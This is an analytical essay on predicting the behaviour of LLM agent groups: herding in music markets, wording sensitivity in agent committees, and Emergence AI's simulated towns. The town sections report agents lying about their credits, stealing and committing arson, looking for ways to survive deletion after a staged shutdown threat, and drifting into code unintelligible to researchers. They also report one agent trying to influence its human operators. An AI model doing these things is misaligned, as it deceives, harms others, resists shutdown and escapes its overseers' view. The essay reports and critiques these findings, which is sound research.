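A song that gets ahead by luck may not stay ahead. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, considers people who choose in turn between a better option B and a worse option A. A's lead can last only if the next person's probability of choosing A is at least as high as A's share of earlier choices.

In his example, 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the first people happened to choose it. If later people weigh their own preference and the earlier choices equally, they choose A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. A's share then falls, which makes the people after them even less likely to choose it.

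How long the correction takes depends on the weight w that people give to earlier choices. The next person chooses A with probability P = 0.15 × (1 − w) + w·s, where s is A's current share. After n choices, the next choice changes s by about (P − s)/n on average, so the gap between s and 15% shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − w). Suppose A received 95% of the first 100 choices. If w is 0.5, A loses its majority after about 520 choices in total, but if w is 0.9, it takes about 390,000 choices. If w is 1, the process is a Pólya urn, and A's share does not move back toward 15% on average.

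Van de Rijt found that the human markets were correcting themselves. He split the downloads in each market into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking by appeal. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 markets, on average from 0.63 to 0.78 under weak influence and from 0.57 to 0.66 under strong influence. In samples of later downloads from the independent markets, where nobody saw any counts, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.75, so the correction was almost complete under weak influence but not under strong. He suggests that early visitors missed many of the best songs because they could try only a few of the 48, while later visitors tried popular songs, which were mostly good.

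In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts swapped the download counts of popular and unpopular songs partway through an experiment with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered. Van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap favoured the worse song and found that the better song regained ground in every pair.

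He then ran a longer experiment in which 5,068 people chose between seven pairs of options, such as two pieces of music. He gave the less appealing option in each pair a false lead of about 93%, and all seven lost their lead. In another version, people saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and the less appealing option kept its lead in two of the seven pairs. Many AI systems likewise show an agent only a few documents or products from a much larger set. If these are selected by popularity, agents may never see a better option that they would have chosen.

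Hashemi and colleagues applied Van de Rijt's test to their LLM markets. The correlation with appeal rose in some markets and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The cascades might still correct themselves eventually, because a market of 720 agents could be much too small to reveal a slow correction, as the example with w = 0.9 shows. Markets run with a model such as GPT-5 also had less to correct, since they stayed fairly close to independent judgment.

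Van de Rijt also notes that U measures differences in share, not rank. A song with 20% in one market and 10% in another adds to U even if it comes first in both. A forecaster who only needs the order of the songs may therefore do well even when U is high. This helps little with the non-reasoning models under strong influence, because appeal predicted their results so poorly.

### What a forecaster can still predict

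A forecaster who can't name the winner can still predict that recommendations will concentrate on a few songs. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, from 0 when all songs have equal shares to close to 1 when one song has everything. Across the 13 models, it averaged 0.45 in the independent markets, 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence. It rose in every model under strong influence and in all but GPT-5 nano under weak influence. In both Music Lab experiments, all eight markets with counts were more unequal than the independent one.

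An aggregate model could in principle forecast the outcome range too. Since the agents have no memory and all see the same counts, the 48 counts describe the whole state of a market. A forecaster could measure how one agent responds to different sets of counts, as Baumann and Starnini did for shared posts, and then use those measurements to draw choices at random without simulating individuals. There are too many possible sets of counts to test each one, so the forecaster would need a simple rule for how agents respond. *Of Songs and Men* proposes such a rule for people and estimates the strength of social influence from the Music Lab results, but this fits a finished experiment and doesn't forecast a new one. An equation that tracks only average shares would miss the winner in most markets, as it does for the urn.

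A market's early counts make its winner easier to predict. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) presents algorithms that use the early course of the Music Lab markets to predict the winners and their final shares. An operator of LLM agents who stopped after 30 turns to look at the counts would have used about 4% of a 720-agent run.

The operator can also make the market more predictable by changing what agents see. In the model from *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), a site that lists products by quality instead of popularity has a predictable winner, and social influence then increases the best product's lead. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues also report experimental evidence in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* that social influence need not make a market unpredictable.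 To list products by quality, the operator first has to know their quality, but could estimate it by asking some agents that see no counts.

Music Lab and its LLM version each compare only two strengths of influence, so they cannot show whether concentration and unpredictability rise gradually between the two or jump at some point. To find out, researchers would have to vary the strength in small steps, for example by showing the counts to 10% of agents, then 20%, and so on.

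### Comparing agents with people

The experiments with people and agents differ in too many ways to give a precise ratio between their results. Agents read the lyrics instead of hearing the songs, and each had to assess four songs, whereas the median visitor to Music Lab listened to one. Agents also recommended songs to others rather than downloading them for themselves, and someone who recommends a song may have more reason to care about its popularity. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

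The factor of four probably understates how much more strongly agents respond to the counts than people do. Even when the order was random, people strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, while most models showed little such preference. Under strong influence, popular songs were at the top, so part of people's herding was probably a response to position rather than to the counts.

Each LLM population also ran on a single model. Agents of the same model had similar tastes despite their different personas. Without any influence, their average Gini coefficient was 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people. Hashemi and colleagues did not test mixed populations, but Van de Rijt's example suggests that mixing could make a large difference. If every agent has a weight of w = 0.9, halving a lucky lead takes about 1,000 times as many choices as the market has had so far. If half the agents have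 a weight of 0.5 instead, and all would choose A equally often on their own, the average weight is 0.7 and halving the lead takes ten times as many choices.

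## Small changes of wording in committees of agents

Unlike the song markets, a committee of LLM agents can reach different decisions without any element of chance if someone rewords the question. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy cases for 20 rounds. They removed every source of randomness, then changed only the wording or layout of the case.

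### Twenty versions of the same case

There were 12 cases, two each on immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance. In nearly all of them, the committee had to choose one of three policies. In one health case, for example, the options were single-payer insurance, a public option alongside private plans, and regulated private insurers. In every round, each agent read the case, a table of the committee's current preferences and the last 15 arguments. It then wrote its own argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

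The committees ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one), so rerunning a committee produced exactly the same transcript. Shimao and colleagues prepared 20 versions of each case: the original, ten rewordings by an AI model and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that the facts, options and constraints stayed the same.

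To measure divergence, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and calculated the distance between every pair of versions:

D(t) = average over all pairs of ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖

Here p_i(t) is the average preference in round t of the committee that read version i. If one committee splits its support 60/30/10 among the options and another splits it 40/40/20, the distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.24. The slope of log D(t) from round 3 to round 20 measures how fast the versions separate.

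The distance grew in nearly every case, and different versions often led to different final decisions. This is a jump with an outcome range of zero, as in Granovetter's crowd. Decisions varied most in one health case and in the cases on basic income, carbon pricing and the ranking of social media posts. Shimao and colleagues chart the variation for each case but do not give an average rate of decision changes in their main text.

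The agents also voted once, independently and without discussion. These votes usually varied less between versions than decisions made after deliberation, especially in the health, basic income and carbon pricing cases. Single answers are therefore already sensitive to wording, and deliberation tends to add to this. The comparison can't show that the exchange between agents causes the added variation, because deliberation also involves 20 rounds of writing. The answers of one agent rereading its own notes for 20 rounds might vary just as much.

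### Reruns at temperature zero

Most users reach a model through its developer's servers. They can set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero, but some randomness remains. Shimao and colleagues used this setting with GPT-4.1-mini and ran each committee about 20 times with identical prompts.

In one immigration case, the agents had roles: a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. At temperature zero, 45% of the runs ended in a decision other than the most common one, compared with 40% at a temperature of 0.7, so lowering the temperature did not make the decision more predictable. Without roles, a majority formed in the first round of every run, and at temperature zero all 20 runs reached the same decision.

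Rounding errors are a likely source of the remaining randomness. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) explains that processors round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

The design of the committee affected how far these differences spread. In the immigration case, the chair changed its preferred option an average of 2.8 times per run, while every other agent averaged less than one change. When Shimao and colleagues removed the chair's instructions, all 20 runs agreed. Shortening the memory from 15 arguments to three slowed the divergence in all four cases where they tried it. But assigning roles had no consistent effect. At temperature zero, runs diverged faster with roles in six of the 12 cases and more slowly in the other six.

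They also tried six wordings of the immigration case with GPT-4.1-mini. Four led to one decision and two to another. Reruns of a single wording had produced different decisions even more often, so this split may not be an effect of wording.

### Errors that double each round

A gap that doubles each round is a simple case of sensitivity to initial conditions. If two committees start 0.01 percentage points apart in their support for an option, they are 10 points apart after ten rounds and 82 after 13. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would delay this divergence by only ten rounds, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If the gap instead grew by 0.01 points each round, it would be only about 0.2 points after 20 rounds.

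The committees diverged far more slowly than a gap that doubles each round, which has a slope of 0.69. For GPT-4.1-mini committees with roles at temperature zero, the slopes ranged from 0.003 to 0.084 and averaged 0.037, which means doubling about every 19 rounds. Even at the steepest slope, the gap only quadruples between round 3 and round 20, so runs that ended far apart must already have been well apart by round 3. A small gap can also change the committee's decision, because a shift of one point can change the winner when two options are nearly tied.

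A positive slope can also come from a gap that grows more slowly than exponentially. A gap that grew in proportion to the number of rounds would give a slope of about 0.10 over the same period. One that grew with the square root of that number, as in a random walk, would give about 0.05, and nine of the 12 measured slopes are lower than the random-walk value. Rounding errors can enter these runs in every round, so random drift could explain much of the divergence.

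### What the word "chaos" requires

*Chaos in reason* (2026), which applies chaos theory to language models, uses the standard definition of a chaotic system as one that is deterministic, never settles into a repeating pattern, and has trajectories that diverge exponentially however close their starting points are. The gap between trajectories grows roughly as e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the maximal Lyapunov exponent, is positive.

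Shimao and colleagues say they haven't proved chaos in this sense. To do so, a researcher would have to show that the gap grows by about the same factor each round over a wide range of sizes, and that a smaller starting difference only delays the separation. The committee would also have to keep changing without settling on a decision or repeating itself, and 20 rounds are too few to establish that.

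The test is difficult to run on text because a prompt can't change by less than one character. The numbers inside a model can be changed by much smaller amounts, but the evidence from those changes is mixed. Islam and colleagues added tiny disturbances to the inputs of Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Disturbances below a certain size disappeared. As they increased the disturbance in minute steps, the model's final internal state stayed constant for long stretches and then jumped. They call the range in which rounding errors dominate "chaotic", but by the standard definition of chaos, even the smallest disturbance would grow.

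Chaos can be proved mathematically for simpler agents. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) analyses agents that repeatedly update their predictions using data that those predictions influence. If all the agents start with the same model and learn at the same rate, one number describes the whole group, and a formula gives its next value from its current one. The paper proves that this formula is chaotic once the agents' combined influence on the data is large enough. No comparable formula exists for a committee that exchanges free text.

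### Close calls between two words

Divergence might instead begin at a few points where the model almost produced a different word. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tested this with a similar committee, the same Qwen model and a health-financing case.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and greedy decoding picks the highest. The margin is the difference between the top two scores. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai took five replies from the discussion and, from the first ten tokens of each, selected the two with the smallest margins and, for comparison, the one with the largest. They then altered the model's internal state once at each selected token, by 0.1% to 100% of its size, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

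At the large margins, the text never changed in 2,560 trials. At the small margins, it changed in 604 of 5,120 trials, or 12%, but that total includes trials with no alteration. An alteration as large as the state itself changed the text 52% of the time, one 30% of that size did so 20% of the time, and those of 10% or less did so 4% of the time. So even at small margins, a moderate alteration usually left the text unchanged. Alterations calculated to reduce the margin changed the text in 43% of trials, while alterations in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%.

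A changed word often had no effect on the outcome. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected 15 of the changes and let the discussion continue to the end after each one. The later text remained different in all 15, but in 11 the preferences and the decision stayed the same. In three, the decision changed. Because the 15 changes were selected, these results show that one altered word can change a decision, but not how often it does.

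### Gradual growth or sudden splits

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If discussion steadily amplifies differences, almost any rewording should matter eventually, and longer discussions should be harder to predict. If divergence starts at close calls, many rewordings should have no effect on the decision and the rest should cause sudden splits. A record of the margins would then show in advance where a split was likely, and forcing the model to use the original word at those points should keep the committee on its original course.

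The average distance D(t) can't distinguish sudden splits from gradual drift. Suppose that each pair of committees has a 5% chance per round of splitting suddenly and then stays the same distance apart. The share of pairs that have split is 14% after three rounds and 64% after 20. The average distance rises smoothly by a factor of 4.5 between those rounds, although no pair has drifted apart gradually. A researcher would have to plot each pair separately to see the difference.

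The experiments so far don't settle whether the divergence comes from close calls or from discussion. Both could contribute, with close calls starting a difference and discussion enlarging it. The experiment with reworded cases did not test whether divergence began at small margins, and the one that examined margins altered the model's internal state instead of the wording. A rewording changes the input to every token that follows, so two transcripts will probably differ within the first few sentences. The outcome then depends on which differences the other agents take up. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai suggest comparing committees with single agents and with groups that don't share messages, which would show whether discussion enlarges the difference.

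### When interaction dampens a change

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same persona written as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona told each agent to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. There were 30 runs per condition.

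When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 98% of the time with the prose persona and 23% with the bulleted one. The next table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when the persona changed from prose to bullets or to a table. It compares games between two agents with games against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates.

| Model | Bullets, against programs | Bullets, two agents | Table, against programs | Table, two agents |
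|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Interaction amplified the effect of the change to bullets for three model families and dampened it for DeepSeek. But it dampened the effect of the change to a table for GPT-5.2 and Claude, so whether interaction amplifies an effect depends on the change as well as the model. Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game and the format of the agents' memory. Across all 48 combinations of model and change, interaction amplified the effect in nine, dampened it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. The researchers did not adjust these results for the number of comparisons, so a few may be due to chance.

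Interaction can amplify a change in an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the game. It also defects by accident with a small probability each round. Raising that probability from 1% to 10% lowers its cooperation rate from 99% to 90% against a program that always cooperates. When two such agents play each other for ten rounds, the same change lowers cooperation from 91% to 45%, because an accident by one makes the other retaliate. Interaction can also dampen a change, for example when the change affects only how agents respond to defection and both agents cooperate throughout.

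The comparison probably overstates amplification somewhat, since the new persona went to both agents in one setting and to only one agent in the other. The personas also differed slightly in wording, as the bulleted list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive", that the prose lacks. That line can't fully explain the result for GPT-5.2, which cooperated 97% of the time with a table containing the same line.

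In a second experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, replied and reposted on a simulated social network for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues changed the agents' profiles from bullets to prose, which also replaced a numerical opinion score with words. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but directed more of their replies and reposts at agents with different opinions, a change that a check of action types alone would have missed. Their tendency to interact with like-minded agents fell by 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means complete separation. It fell by 0.04 for Gemini and did not change significantly for Claude or DeepSeek.

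### Varying the wording in a forecast

An operator who removes all randomness and gets the same decision 1,000 times has learned the result for only one wording. A forecast for cases people will write later has to cover other wordings too.

Suppose a committee chooses option A 90% of the time under half of all plausible wordings and 10% of the time under the other half. A forecaster who runs one wording 200 times will estimate a probability close to 90% or 10%, with a standard error of about two points. But for a case with unknown wording, the true probability is 50%, so the forecast is off by 40 points. Its average Brier score is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always answers 50%. Testing 20 random wordings ten times each also takes 200 runs, but reduces the typical error to nine points.

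Testing 200 wordings once each would reduce it further, to 3.5 points, but would not show whether disagreement came from the wording or from chance. Running each wording several times would show this. If runs of the same wording agree but different wordings give different results, the forecaster can improve the forecast by testing the exact text the committee will receive. If runs of the same wording already disagree, as in the immigration case, knowing the exact text won't help much.

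Ye and colleagues provide a checklist, TRAILS, of features to vary. It covers wording, the order of instructions, the names of agents and the format of their memory, as well as real changes to the system such as a different model or network. Testing every combination would be impractical, so they recommend first stating which conclusion has to hold. A forecaster who only needs to know whether most committees will reject an option can ignore changes that affect only the size of the majority.

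The forecaster could try to replace some of these runs with an aggregate model. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* offers a physics-based model, which predicts that a group will jump to a shared bias once its agents conform strongly enough. This threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and on noise, such as that from a higher temperature. The forecaster would still have to measure how a rewording changes the agents' initial bias or conformity.

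### Averaging over many committees

Averaging over many committees can make the share that choose each option predictable, even when individual decisions are not. If 1,000 committees each receive a wording drawn independently from the example above, about 500 will choose option A, with a standard deviation of 16. An operator who cares about the total can plan for that amount of variation.

The calculation fails if the committees share a prompt template. A small edit to the template could then move all of them from 90% support for option A to 10% at once, and adding more committees would not reduce that risk. Averaging also doesn't remove shared bias, so if debate leads most committees to the same biased conclusion, the average will be predictable but wrong.

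A forecaster might be able to predict the general character of a long discussion without being able to predict each message. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, seven models debated 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a stable style and content that depended more on the model than on the topic. Such a prediction is less useful when a committee has to choose between nearly tied options, because two discussions of the same character can still end in different votes.

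For a single important decision, an operator can run the committee on many wordings and take the majority result. Suppose the committee chooses option A over option B under 60% of wordings. The majority result across 25 wordings will be A 85% of the time, and across 101 wordings it will be A 98% of the time. This takes a lot of computation, since a committee of five agents needs 100 replies for 20 rounds, and 101 committees need 10,100. If the wordings split evenly between the options, the majority is equally likely to favor either one, however many committees the operator runs.

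## Simulated towns run for weeks

A discussion of 20 rounds may be too short to show how a group of agents develops, so researchers have built simulated towns in which LLM agents move around, talk, remember one another and run their own affairs. Among the early examples, Smallville, a 2023 Stanford University project, covered only a few simulated days, and Project Sid, which placed agents in the video game Minecraft, lasted only four hours. In 2026, the company Emergence AI ran towns for about two weeks each and compared different language models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results, and the company's web report of the same name adds some figures.

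Emergence AI builds AI agents for businesses and systems to coordinate them, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, is an author of the paper and argues from the results that agents need a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof. The company may therefore benefit if customers conclude that language models are unsafe on their own. But it has released its prompts and logs, so others can check its counts.

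### Five towns with the same rules

Each town started with ten agents and had more than 40 locations, such as a library and a town hall. The agents had over 120 tools, kept diaries and had roles such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. Their energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could get more by winning a grant that the others voted on, receiving a gift or stealing. Agents could also propose laws at the town hall. A proposal took effect if 70% approved, even if it removed an agent from the town.

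The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and setting fire to buildings. In four towns, all ten agents used the same model. In the fifth, three agents used Gemini, three used Grok, two used Claude and two used GPT-5 mini.

The table shows one run per town. A false plea is a message in which an agent claimed to have no credits when, according to the town's records, it had some.

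| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | False pleas | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within four days | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 | 15 |

The Claude town was still intact on day 16. Its agents had cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. The Grok agents fought from the first evening. The GPT-5 mini agents hardly fought, but they failed to do what they needed to survive.

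The crime figures are rough. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Their paper also attributes 28 arsons to one agent, Flora, in one passage and 56 in another. Totals also depend on how long a town lasted. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, and the Claude and Grok towns both had about one false plea a day.

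### A second version with staged shocks

Emergence AI released a second version in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day trial with seven towns, whereas Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports eight. Each town again had ten agents. The models were newer and mostly stronger. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced their predecessors, and the trial added Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max from three more developers.

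This time, after the towns had developed, the researchers staged shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Нова притеснителна симулация* (2026) that one shock was a false claim that human lawmakers were about to shut down the agents' world. Agents who believed that humans might end the experiment looked for ways to survive deletion. In another scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" a member of their group.

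The agents also developed their own ways of speaking. Gazzetta.gr reports that 40% to 55% of messages in the Claude, Gemini and GPT towns became unintelligible to the researchers. GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini agents' messages became wordy and full of jargon. After a ban on contact with outsiders, Claude agents stopped using the word "contact" and continued in code. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral agents were the easiest to follow. Nitta said that his team had expected more capable models to be safer but saw more devious behaviour from them.

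Only a comparison with identical towns without shocks could show whether the shocks caused any of this. The models also changed between versions, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the shocks.

Comparing the versions gives mixed evidence about how well a town's outcome predicts what will happen with a later model. The Grok town again ended on day four, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The GPT-5 mini agents had also died out, but the town with GPT-5.5 agents kept going for more than two weeks.

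### How many runs a claim needs

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration of the first version "several times", without saying how many, and report one representative run of each. The numbers varied between runs, but the researchers say each town's general behaviour was consistent.

Suppose that a Claude town has a probability p of collapsing in any given run. The probability that n independent runs all avoid collapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this at least 5% are compatible with the observation at the 95% level, so the highest compatible value is

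p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a collapse | Highest compatible probability of collapse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single intact town is thus compatible with a collapse probability of up to 95%, and 20 intact towns are compatible with a probability of up to about 14%. To establish that the risk is below 1%, an operator would need 299 runs without a collapse. Likewise, if we treat Grok's two towns as runs of the same process, both collapses are compatible with a collapse probability as low as 22%.

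Far fewer runs are needed to show that the choice of model matters. Suppose that four Claude towns all survive and four Grok towns all collapse. If the model made no difference, the four collapses would be equally likely to fall on any of the 70 possible sets of four towns, so the probability of this exact split would be 1/70, or 1.4%. With three towns of each kind it would be 1/20, and with one of each it would be 1/2. If "several" means at least four runs per model, and all the runs of each model ended the same way, Akkil and colleagues have good evidence that Claude and Grok towns differ in survival. Publishing the outcome of every run would show whether those conditions hold.

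Survival is easy to count, but the consistency of general behaviour is partly a matter of judgment. The researchers labelled each town themselves, and the labels do not always fit their definitions. They labelled the GPT-5 mini town "dysfunction without governance", which they define as requiring an intact population, but all its agents died. They define collapse as fewer than half of the agents remaining, and by that definition both this town and the mixed one collapsed.

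The 683 crimes in the Gemini town do not make up for having only one such town, because the crimes were not independent. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first evening, and the victim hit back within the same minute. Just over an hour later, a third agent threatened and robbed that victim, who threatened the robber in return. If one early punch can lead to a week of retaliation, we may learn little more from a town with hundreds of crimes than from one with ten.

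Comparisons across a few towns also produce coincidences. Emergence AI infers a trade-off between creativity and stability because the Gemini town had both the richest ideas and the most violence. If two rankings of five towns were unrelated, the same town would still come first in both a fifth of the time.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had successive generations of agents play a game in which each could give up resources to benefit another. They repeated the simulation with different random seeds. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more on average than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. But behaviour also differed between seeds within each model, an early sign that a single run per model can mislead even when the models differ on average.

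Repeated runs also show how uncertain a measured difference is. Ye and colleagues ran their short prisoner's dilemma 30 times per condition, and the 95% interval for the 75-point fall in GPT-5.2's cooperation still spanned 62 to 88 points. As with the committees, a forecaster would also have to vary the wording.

The main obstacle to repeating the runs is the computation required. The second version used over 850,000 calls to language models and nearly 50 billion tokens, so running every town 20 times would take about 17 million calls and a trillion tokens. Shorter runs would help for outcomes that appear early. Running twenty Grok towns for four days each would take no more simulated time than five full runs, and would give a usable estimate of how often such a town collapses.

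### Early signs and tipping points

Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could forecast a town's outcome, because the five towns had visibly diverged within a week. But the Grok and GPT-5 mini towns had died out by then, so a test of this idea must check whether any earlier measurement would have predicted which towns survived.

Early crime would not have predicted which towns survived. Akkil and colleagues had a language model check every action and flag possible violations. These raw counts include failed attempts and false alarms, but they are available for each day. By the third day, the Grok town had 244 flags (0 survivors), the Gemini town 90 (10 survivors), the mixed town 30 (3 survivors), the GPT-5 mini town 12 (0 survivors) and the Claude town none (10 survivors). The towns with the most and the second-fewest flags both died out.

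Energy would probably be a better guide. A forecaster could write a small system-dynamics model with two stocks, energy and credits, and measure how quickly agents use and replenish them in the first two days. If nobody recharges, the forecaster can use the model to calculate when the agents will die. This might have been enough to forecast the GPT-5 mini town, where the agents neglected survival. The Grok town would be harder to forecast, because its agents' rate of recharging may have depended on how often they robbed and fought one another.

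Emergence AI also claims that agent societies reach tipping points at which coordination either emerges fully or collapses. A sudden collapse is not enough to establish this. If ten agents start with the same energy, lose it at the same rate and never recharge, they will all die at about the same time, even if they never interact.

The comparison between towns doesn't show a jump either, because replacing the model behind all ten agents is a large change. Researchers could look for a jump by varying the starting credits from one to six, or the number of Gemini agents from none to ten, and running each setting many times.

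Path dependence is an equally open question. The platform stores memories, conversations and relationships in a database, so it seems well suited to testing this by copying a town's early state and continuing from it. Researchers could take two towns that run the same model and continue each one 20 times from day three.

### What happened to Claude agents among other models

The most widely repeated finding is that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town, although none had done so in the Claude town. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift: an agent's behaviour partly follows the norms of those around it. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

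The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade, the risk researcher, committed all three on day 10, threatening Flora once and robbing it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, but that is weak evidence that its behavior changed. At Kade's mixed-town rate of three in 4,122 actions, it would have committed 1.3 violations on average in the Claude town, with about a 26% chance of committing none. That chance is even higher if the three violations count as a single episode.

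Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so Kade may have had the same disposition in both towns and been provoked in only one. If agents absorb norms gradually, forecasters have to run whole populations for a long time. If agents only react to provocation, forecasters could test one agent by giving it a history in which another agent has burned its home twice, much as the naming-game researchers tested their models on different memories.

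Grok agents changed in the opposite direction, with violations making up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a law-abiding majority, yet elsewhere they say the Claude agents in the same town lived among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, because two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations.

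Differences in roles complicate the comparison, since the three Grok agents in the mixed town had only three of the ten roles. But the model also matters. The risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok town, about 50 times its rate when it ran on Claude in the mixed town.

The mixed town's crime curve flattened in the second week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but seven of the ten had died by the end, and the loss of the most violent agents could also explain the change. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and Verdict reports that Mira also voted to remove its partner after both had turned to arson.

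### Whether a town forecasts anything outside itself

Hundreds of runs would still show a forecaster only how agents behave in this town, where the rules encourage some of the behaviour they prohibit. Agents have a need called influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, while also describing violence as criminal. A successful theft can yield up to ten credits, more than three times an agent's starting balance. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some roles also encourage conflict. The conflict mediator's instructions recommend physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's include taking what it can.

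Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. This is reasonable for comparing models, since they all face the same temptations. But the number of crimes depends on how strong those temptations are, and few businesses would give a purchasing agent tools for committing crimes such as arson.

The agents may also have realised that they were in a simulation. Their prompt describes "an agent civilization" with landmarks, changing weather and many secrets to uncover, which resembles the opening of a game. Emergence AI reports that Mira treated the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether posts on the town's billboard could influence them. An agent might behave better if it suspects a test, or worse if it thinks it is playing a game in which nobody gets hurt.

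The wider field has not solved validation either. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed social simulations built on language models. Many studies relied only on subjective judgments that the agents seemed believable, and even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that a simulation behaved like the system it represented. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to worsen the old difficulties of agent-based modelling, partly because nobody can easily trace why a model made a given choice.

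Ye and colleagues point out that a realistic simulation can still give conclusions that depend on arbitrary design choices. In their simulated social network, changing how often agents became active altered how strongly like-minded agents clustered in all four models. A simulated town has many more settings like this, such as how fast energy falls.

Defenders of the method reply that these problems can be solved. Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that such simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies, and may be used more widely as models improve. Akkil and colleagues present their towns as illustrations, not proof of cause and effect, and argue that short tests of single agents can't reveal effects that take weeks to build up.

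Another reply is that the review mainly concerns simulations in which language models stand in for people. To forecast how AI agents will behave, a simulation can use the same systems that a company plans to deploy, so nobody has to show that they resemble humans. This is a strong point in favour of the towns, but it does not show that the towns resemble the settings where the agents will be deployed. A Claude agent in a simulated town faces hunger, arson and elections, which a Claude agent in a customer-service system will not face.

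One run of a town can still show that a behavior is possible, such as a Claude agent stealing from another agent after repeated attacks, and a developer could use that to design further tests. Using the towns to rank models for deployment is riskier, because the ranking can depend on which kind of misconduct is counted. In the same experiment, the Claude town had the fewest crimes but the most false pleas.

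An operator could test such forecasts by simulating its own system many times before launch, with the same prompts, tools and permissions. It would record a probability for each outcome of interest, such as more than ten blocked payments in the first month, and score these forecasts after launch against what happened. A forecaster could also test predictions against records from agent populations already in use, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, if the simulation used that population's rules and the forecaster fixed the predictions before looking at the data.

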